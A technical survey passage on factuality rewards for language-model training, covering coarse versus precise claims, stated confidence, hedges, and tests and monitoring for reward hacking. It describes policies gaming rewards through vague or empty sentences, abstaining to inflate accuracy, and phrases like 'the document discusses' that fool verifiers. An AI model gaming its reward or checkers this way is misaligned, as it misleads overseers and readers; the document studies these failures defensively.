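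The researchers tested five models on biographies and on general factual questions. They varied the threshold, plotted the error rate against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. For biographies, making doubtful claims less specific gave an area 21% smaller on average than deleting them, compared with 13% smaller for the general questions. The method improved by only 7 to 8% on asking the model to revise each doubtful claim, so most of the benefit came from working claim by claim. The method can't help when the model is confident and wrong. Because the information measure counts false claims as well as true ones, the share of information kept is hard to interpret without the error rate.

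### What a coarser claim should earn

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, which makes it easy to see when a less specific claim is worthwhile. Its method, compositional selective specificity, proposes one coarser version of each claim and scores both versions against the evidence. It keeps the precise claim if its score passes one threshold, uses the coarser claim if that claim's score passes another, and otherwise omits both. The measure gives 1 point for a supported precise claim, 0.6 for a supported coarse claim and 0 for an omitted claim, and deducts 1 point for an unsupported claim of either kind.

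Let p be the chance that the evidence supports the precise claim and q the chance that it supports the coarser one. The expected credits are:

- for the precise claim, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- for the coarser claim, 0.6q − (1 − q) = 1.6q − 1

The less specific statement therefore has the higher expected reward when p is less than 0.8q. If Varnholt's decade of birth is certain, giving the exact date is better when confidence in the date is above 80%. At 90% confidence, the date scores 0.80 on average and the decade scores 0.60. At 70%, the date scores only 0.40. Leaving the claim out is best when p is below 50% and q is below 62.5%.

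A harsh enough penalty brings back most of the incentive to be vague. If an unsupported claim loses λ points, giving the decade scores higher on average than giving the date when p is below q(0.6 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the date has to be at least 96% as reliable as the decade to score as well.

Huang and colleagues ran the method on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The table compares the method with other ways of handling doubtful claims. Utility is the average number of points per claim.

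| Treatment of doubtful claims | Claims kept | Supported | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete the claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, thresholds tuned on other prompts | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
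| Coarsen or delete, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

The tuned method raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7% and kept 93.8% of the specificity. Deletion alone accounts for most of that improvement. The published totals imply that the tuned method coarsened only about 260 claims (2%) and kept almost the same number of precise claims as the deletion method. They also imply that about 900 of the original claims were unsupported, and that only about 250 of these had a supported coarser version. The other 650 were unsupported at both levels. Coarsening fixes claims that are too precise, but most of the unsupported claims in these answers had some other fault, or the proposed rewrite wasn't coarse enough.

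Thresholds that are too strict make text needlessly vague. In a smaller pilot on LongFact, the fixed thresholds kept 59% of the specificity and the tuned ones kept 94%, although more than 99% of claims were supported in both cases. Huang and colleagues warn that coarsening could make a weak system look trustworthy through vagueness alone, so they want developers to report the share of supported claims together with how much specificity an answer keeps and how much of that specificity the evidence supports.

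As a training reward, the rule would let a model exploit the flat 0.6 by giving vague answers, because "born in the twentieth century" would score the same as "born in 1931" and be less likely to be wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) avoids this with a graded score. A wrong answer gets −1 and no answer gets 0. A correct answer scores higher the more specific it is, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a span of 1,000 years to 1 for a single day.

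The table applies their formula to a policy that is right 60% of the time about the day of Varnholt's birth, 95% about the year, 99% about the decade and always about the century.

| Answer | Credit if correct | Chance of being right | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 1931 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1931 | 0.54 | 95% | 0.46 |
| The 1930s | 0.36 | 99% | 0.35 |
| The twentieth century | 0.18 | 100% | 0.18 |

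The answer that gives the year scores best, and a careful writer would choose it too. Factual precision would instead rank the four answers from least to most detailed, with the least detailed first.

Ellinger and Groh used this score to evaluate models, not to train them. For training, they sampled 20 answers to each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, found the most specific value that at least 16 answers agreed on, and trained the model to give that value. If there was no such value, they trained it to say "I don't know". On dates, this raised the accuracy of Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, from 38% to 70% and its average score from −0.24 to 0.30. Shortening every date to the year gave higher accuracy (75%) but a score of only 0.15, so the model had learned something better than always leaving out the day and month. For the largest model, Gemma 4 31B,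 training worked less well than shortening every date, with scores of 0.16 and 0.30 respectively.

In a separate comparison on other kinds of question, the researchers ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and used specificity only to choose between two correct answers. Under this rule, a generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. If specificity only breaks ties, it counts too little to make up for the times a precise answer is wrong.

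### Stating confidence instead

A writer can also keep the precise claim and say how reliable it is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A checker rates how accurate the sentence is, and the main part of the reward is

f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

where f is the accuracy rating and c the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a sentence with a 60% chance of being true, the expected reward is highest at c = 0.6, so the policy gains most by reporting its real chance of being right. On biographies, the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.085 for the trained Llama model. It was 0.20 for an earlier method, LUQ, which needs many sampled answers.

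This removes the reason to hide doubt but not the reason to avoid doubtful facts. Even when the stated confidence exactly matches the accuracy, the formula gives an expected −0.67 for a date that is right 60% of the time and −0.06 for a decade that is right 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for accuracy and informativeness, and they checked the trained models for reward hacking by looking at length, accuracy, sentence variety and vocabulary richness. A model that had replaced dates with decades could pass all of these checks.

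In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the model reasons about the question, lists its claims with a confidence for each, and writes a final answer from the claims above a chosen threshold, showing the reader their confidences. The training examples give supported claims a confidence above 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. The answer can therefore include an undocumented detail and mark it as uncertain, whereas most of the rewards in earlier sections would treat the detail as false or ignore it.

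One factuality reward gives 0.4 points for each correct claim and takes away 0.6 for each incorrect one, so a claim is worth including above 60% confidence. If the claims fail automated checks for relevance and verifiability, the whole answer gets −1, which should discourage uncheckable statements. But a generic claim about the right subject would still pass.

Liu and Wang found that they couldn't train accuracy and confidence with a single reward. Most claims became correct as training went on, so the model could score well by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence values ended up above 0.9. So they trained confidence separately, on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence. With this method, 65.9% of the claims in biographies were correct, compared with 47.1% for a model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward. The comparison isn't quite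 fair, because Liu and Wang's model lists its own claims, while VeriScore extracted the other model's. The confidence values are only a rough guide, since a correct biography claim had a higher value than an incorrect one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### How to score "probably 1931"

Models, like people, usually express doubt in words. If the policy writes "Varnholt was probably born in 1931", the effect of "probably" on the reward depends on how the extractor handles that word.

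If the extractor strips the hedge from "Varnholt was probably born in 1931", the policy gets the same credit or penalty as it would for a flat statement. This reward gives the policy no incentive to keep "probably", and a second reward from a judge that favours confident prose could remove it. If the extractor skips hedged sentences, the policy can avoid penalties for invented dates by adding "probably" to each one. If the extractor keeps the hedge, the verifier needs a rule for what contradicts the claim. A source that gives 1932 shows that the guess was wrong, but not that it was unreasonable, so a lenient verifier might label the claim unresolved.

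Scoring the claim and the hedge separately avoids these problems. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that extracts hedges from a sentence, including indirect ones such as "sounds familiar" in "August 2011 sounds familiar". A checker could then convert each hedge into a probability c and give credit of 1 − (z − c)², where z is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong.

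If "probably" means 70% confidence, the hedged sentence earns 0.91 when the year is right and 0.51 when it is wrong. A flat statement, which counts as 100%, earns 1 or 0. On average, the hedge earns more when confidence is below 85%, and the flat statement earns more when it is above.

Jiang and colleagues prefer a less precise claim to a hedged one, partly because it is unclear how much certainty "likely" or "I guess" conveys. Ellinger and Groh add that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

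A firm, less specific claim works well with a hedged detail. "She was born in 1931, probably in May" is firm about the year and hedges only the month. A checker that treats the sentence as a single claim would lose this distinction. With TriQua, Liu and colleagues' format for scoring a core statement and its details separately, a checker could credit the year and judge the month on its own.

### Where honest coarseness ends

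A less specific claim is honest if it is checkable and supported, and if no more specific claim has adequate support. "She grew up in a time of great change" fails the first condition, as does the rewrite about Miguel Díaz's uncommon birthdate. "Born in the 1930s" fails the second if the policy has good grounds for the exact date. If one obituary gives Varnholt's birth date as 3 May 1931 and another as 5 March 1931, "born in 1931" meets both conditions and is better than stating either date as fact.

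Jiang and colleagues' rule for rewrites comes close to combining the two conditions. A rewritten claim must hold for every answer still under consideration and for none of those already ruled out. "Born in a city" would break this rule if the model had already ruled out most cities. But the method only instructs a language model to follow the rule and does not check whether it did.

The second condition is hard to enforce because the verifier reads retrieved documents, while the policy often writes from memory. If the documents give 3 May 1931 and the policy can reliably recall only the decade, "the 1930s" is an honest answer even though the documents support a more specific one. Requiring the most specific claim in the documents would train this policy to guess. But if the reward required only that the documents support the claim, a policy that could reliably recall the full date could still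 answer with just the decade.

With a graded score that penalises errors, there is no need to determine which of the two applies. Under Ellinger and Groh's formula, the policy in the table above does best by giving the year. A policy that is right about the day 95% of the time would average 0.90 for the full date and at most 0.54 for the year. Any policy that can tell how reliable it is scores highest by being as specific as its knowledge justifies. The score still rewards luck, since a policy that knows nothing about Varnholt could guess "the twentieth century" and average 0.18. Yona and colleagues' test for trivial answers suggests correcting this by giving no credit for anything that a reader could have guessed from the question.

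## How to test a reward for vagueness before and during training

The calculations so far use assumed rates, such as a 98% chance that the evidence supports a generic claim. A team that has built a reward can measure these rates before training by using it to score sentences whose truth and specificity the team already knows. During training, the team can look for the same evasions in the policy's answers.

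### One fact in six versions

The team starts with several hundred facts with known answers, some of which should concern obscure subjects, because missing evidence mostly affects those. It prepares six versions of each fact: precise and true, precise and false, coarse, ambiguous, uncheckable, and left out. It then puts each version in the same place in the same answer and scores all six with the complete reward, from extractor to final number. If an evasive version scores higher than the precise true one, the reward favours evasion on facts of that type.

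Suppose Edda Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931. The test sentence follows a sentence about the laboratory she shared with Mina Roskell, so "she" could mean either woman. The rest of the biography has ten claims, eight supported and two contradicted. The table's numbers are illustrative. The second column shows how the checker treats 100 sentences of each type, and bold marks an evasive version that scores higher than the true date.

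| Version | Supported / contradicted / unresolved / no claim | Precision, unresolved claims get no credit | Precision, unresolved claims dropped | Points added (+1, −1, 0) | Points added, weighted by specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931. (true) | 70 / 3 / 27 / 0 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Varnholt was born on 12 August 1934. (false) | 4 / 66 / 30 / 0 | 0.731 | 0.753 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
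| Varnholt was born in the 1930s. | 95 / 0 / 5 / 0 | **0.814** | **0.817** | **0.95** | 0.34 |
| She was born on 3 May 1931. (ambiguous) | 55 / 15 / 20 / 10 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Varnholt was born into a changing world. | 5 / 0 / 5 / 90 | **0.797** | 0.801 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (left out) | – | **0.800** | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses Ellinger and Groh's scale, on which a correct day scores 1 and a correct decade scores 0.36, and gives the uncheckable sentence no credit.

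All four rules score the true date well above the false one, so a team that tested only true sentences against false ones would approve every rule. But under the first rule, the policy does better by giving the decade, writing an empty sentence or saying nothing. The next two rules favour only the decade, and the last favours none of these evasions.

If a policy is unsure of the date, its expected score for stating one depends on the top two rows and on the probability p that the date is right. Under the weighted rule, the expected score is 0.67p − 0.62(1 − p), which is higher than the decade's 0.34 if p is above about 75%. A policy that is less sure can therefore honestly give the less precise answer without scoring lower for it. Under the unweighted sum, the date scores lower than the decade even if the policy is certain of the date, which is a fault in the reward.

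A single scoring run isn't enough. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, the extractor returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Detecting a small difference in scores therefore takes many facts. With the rates above, the uncheckable sentence scores 0.006 higher than the true date under the first rule. That difference could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 facts, but not in a test of 1,000.

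A language model can write the versions, but people should check them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing what they claimed. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which sound like filler but assert something new. For 67% of the first 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the amount claimed had changed. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve this. A program that rejected phrases on a fixed list cut the figure to 11%.

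### What tests of existing checkers found

The same researchers tested seven language models as judges of whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes to format or word order, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or more forceful. Of the edits that strengthened a claim, they missed the removal of a hedge most often, changing their verdict 21% of the time. A verifier with this weakness would often give "born in 1931" and "probably born in 1931" the same label.

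An easier test is to remove the evidence, since a verifier should then leave every claim unresolved. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) reports this control for two models. Qwen answered "not enough information" every time, and Llama did so or gave an invalid answer in all but one case. Passing this test shows little about harder cases, because a verifier that answers correctly without evidence can still accept a claimed date of birth when its evidence is an obituary that mentions only the funeral.

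Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether empty text can raise a score. They studied six automatic methods for judging whether a summary agrees with its source. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses" among them. They then added to the end of each summary either "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document, and compared the scores before and after.

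Four methods scored the extended summaries about 0.1 to 0.15 higher, roughly the same increase they gave when a person corrected a real error. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck, the small verifier from the Reddit audit, raised its score for a claim about water having "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49 after the phrase was added. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the summary directly, hardly changed its scores. However, it sometimes relied on prior knowledge. When the source contradicted common knowledge, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources.

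In a claim-based reward, a good extractor would discard "the document discusses" before it reached the verifier. The risk is greater for rewards in which a small model reads the whole answer. Adding an unrelated true sentence from the source also raised most of the scores, often by as much as a correction did, and no extractor would discard such a sentence.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated part of this study on summaries of long documents, using its harmless edits but not its appended phrases. Scores again changed even though the meaning had not. MiniCheck was among the steadier methods but had trouble with reworded negations, especially in legal texts. Broad claims, which resemble many parts of the source, generally scored lower than narrow ones on legal judgments and science fiction stories, and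 higher on computer science papers. Whether a checker favours general statements can therefore depend on the subject, so a team should run the six-version test on the kind of text it will train on.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They wrote five versions of each of 100 answers, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most facts altered. Scores from a method that splits answers into claims had a correlation of −0.87 with the level of alteration, compared with −0.62 to −0.74 for six models prompted to give an overall score. This supports checking claims separately, but the altered versions mix errors with lost detail. In the published example, one edit changes "two days earlier" to "several days earlier", and others change dates outright. The researchers did not test harmless edits, which they say a full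 evaluation also needs.

### Signs to watch during training

A reward can pass these tests and still go wrong, because the policy may find wording that nobody thought to test. The team therefore needs a fixed set of prompts that it never trains on. About every 20 steps, the interval used in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the team has the current policy answer these prompts and saves the answers, claim lists and labels. Several counts are worth plotting next to the reward.

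| Change | What it may mean | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims per sentence | General remarks are replacing details | Shorter sentences, more explanation, a different extractor |
| More unresolved claims | The policy is stating things that nobody can check | Failed searches, a stricter verifier, better recall of obscure facts |
| Fewer unresolved claims | The policy is avoiding poorly documented facts | Fewer invented details, a more lenient verifier |
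| More text that yields no claim | Uncheckable remarks are filling space | Headings, requested advice, honest statements about missing information |
| Lower specificity | Decades are replacing dates | The policy has stopped guessing |
| Fewer correct claims per answer | The policy is saying less | Less repetition and padding |

None of these changes is proof on its own. For example, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that answers grew longer during training while precision on the checklist rose from 0.88 to nearly 0.98. The added length alone could suggest padding, but the researchers attribute it mainly to their reward for covering more of the checklist's facts.

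Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded a Llama-based model only when every sentence in its answer had support. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and coverage of the points that a good answer needed fell from 36% to 16%. A plot of the reward would show only the improvement. In early runs, answers became much shorter within a few steps, so a team that waits until the end of training to check may miss the useful moment to stop.

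The share of unresolved claims is the hardest sign to interpret because it depends so much on the verifier. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers about veterinary medicine, human annotators found that almost half of the claims could not be verified from the supplied excerpts, while some open models judged only about 20% to be unverifiable. A team should therefore track the share with the same verifier throughout and have people label a sample to check whether its level is plausible.

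A team can measure specificity with Goren and colleagues' information score or, more simply, by counting how many dates give a day, a year or only a decade. If specificity falls, a direct question can show whether the vagueness comes from evasion or honest uncertainty. The team asks the policy 20 times for Varnholt's exact date of birth. If 19 answers agree on the correct date but the biography says "the 1930s", the policy is leaving out something it can recall. If the answers scatter across the decade, the biography is as precise as it should be. A policy that has learned to decline may need an instruction to give its best guess.

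The team can also test the monitoring itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases to reproduce reward hacking and identify when it began. Similarly, a team could run a short training job with a verifier that accepts every vague sentence. If the answers become visibly vaguer but none of the plotted counts changes, the counts need replacing.

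### Checker errors and gaps in the reward

Once a sign appears, the team has to find out which part of the reward caused it. For rewards based on checklists, the team can use the panel of three models from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers used this panel to count the training verifier's errors. They included only credits that were new since the last saved version of the policy, because those show what the policy is currently learning.

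In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reward kept rising until the end. But the panel's score stopped improving partway through, and performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The reward alone would have given the team no reason to stop.

To find gaps in the checklist, the researchers asked the same panel of three models to compare answers with and without it. The panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Since the strong verifier mostly applied the checklist correctly, this suggests that the checklist left something out. About 90% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should contain and 9% to things it should avoid. Over training, the average answer grew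 from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Claim-based rewards allow the same split, with one extra step because the list of claims changes with every answer:

1. Keep the claims and evidence fixed and have other verifiers label them. If they reject many claims that the training verifier accepted, the verifier is at fault.
2. Run a different extractor on the same answers. If it finds false claims that the training extractor skipped, the extractor is at fault.
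3. Show judges the question and the old and new answers without any claim list. If the claims hold up but the judges prefer the old answer, the scoring rule leaves out something that matters.

The model that Chen and colleagues trained on precision alone showed the pattern in step 3.

A reward that turns dates into decades would pass steps 1 and 2, because the coarser claims are true. Only step 3 can reveal the lost detail, and only if the judges prefer the more precise answer. The six versions of the Varnholt sentence can also test whether they do. If a judge has no preference between the biography with the date and the one with the decade, it needs a more direct question, such as which answer gives the reader more usable detail.

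### Counting the questions a model doesn't answer

A policy can also improve its accuracy by attempting fewer questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by reporting a *hedging rate*, the percentage of questions a model doesn't attempt, next to its accuracy. The table shows results for four models on 2,104 factual questions without search. The figures date from December 2025 and newer models have since replaced these four, but the arithmetic still applies.

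| Model | Correct, all questions | Not attempted | Correct, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

Overall accuracy puts o3 slightly ahead of GPT-5, although o3 answered about 41% of the questions wrong, compared with about 31% for GPT-5. Accuracy on attempted questions puts GPT-5 mini well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash answered almost twice as many questions correctly. A reader who sees all three columns can decide how much a wrong answer matters.

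Training can raise a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts without adding knowledge. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison on SimpleQA, a method called FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the share of questions declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

A model can leave a fact out of a biography without saying "I don't know", so counting those statements misses the omission. Cheng and colleagues' questions about images can catch omissions because people listed the essential facts for each answer in advance. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers those facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 58.8% and 67.7%. Their combined accuracy was similar, at 44.1% and 46.9%, but GPT-5 more often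 left out essential facts and Gemini more often got things wrong. For biographies, a team could label each expected fact as correct, wrong, correct but coarse, openly declined, or missing.

### Why some people still have to read the answers

A second checker helps only where it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the training verifier and the panel all accept "an influential figure in her field" on the basis of any flattering obituary. Their labels agree, so the gap between them stays at zero while the policy writes more such sentences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its panel may share failures with the training verifiers. When science experts graded the same answers, the panel's three models agreed with them about as well as the strong training verifier did, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement, compared with the verifier's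 80.1.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and were biased against heavily paraphrased text. The paper advises users to validate a checker by hand in their own field.

Human readers are not a perfect standard either. The two people who labelled 300 claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of them, and both thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Two readers per answer are therefore a sensible minimum. They should see answers from before and after training in random order, without scores or claim lists, and write down what they learned about the person from each answer. The sample should include many sentences from which the extractor took no claims, because the reward has never checked those.
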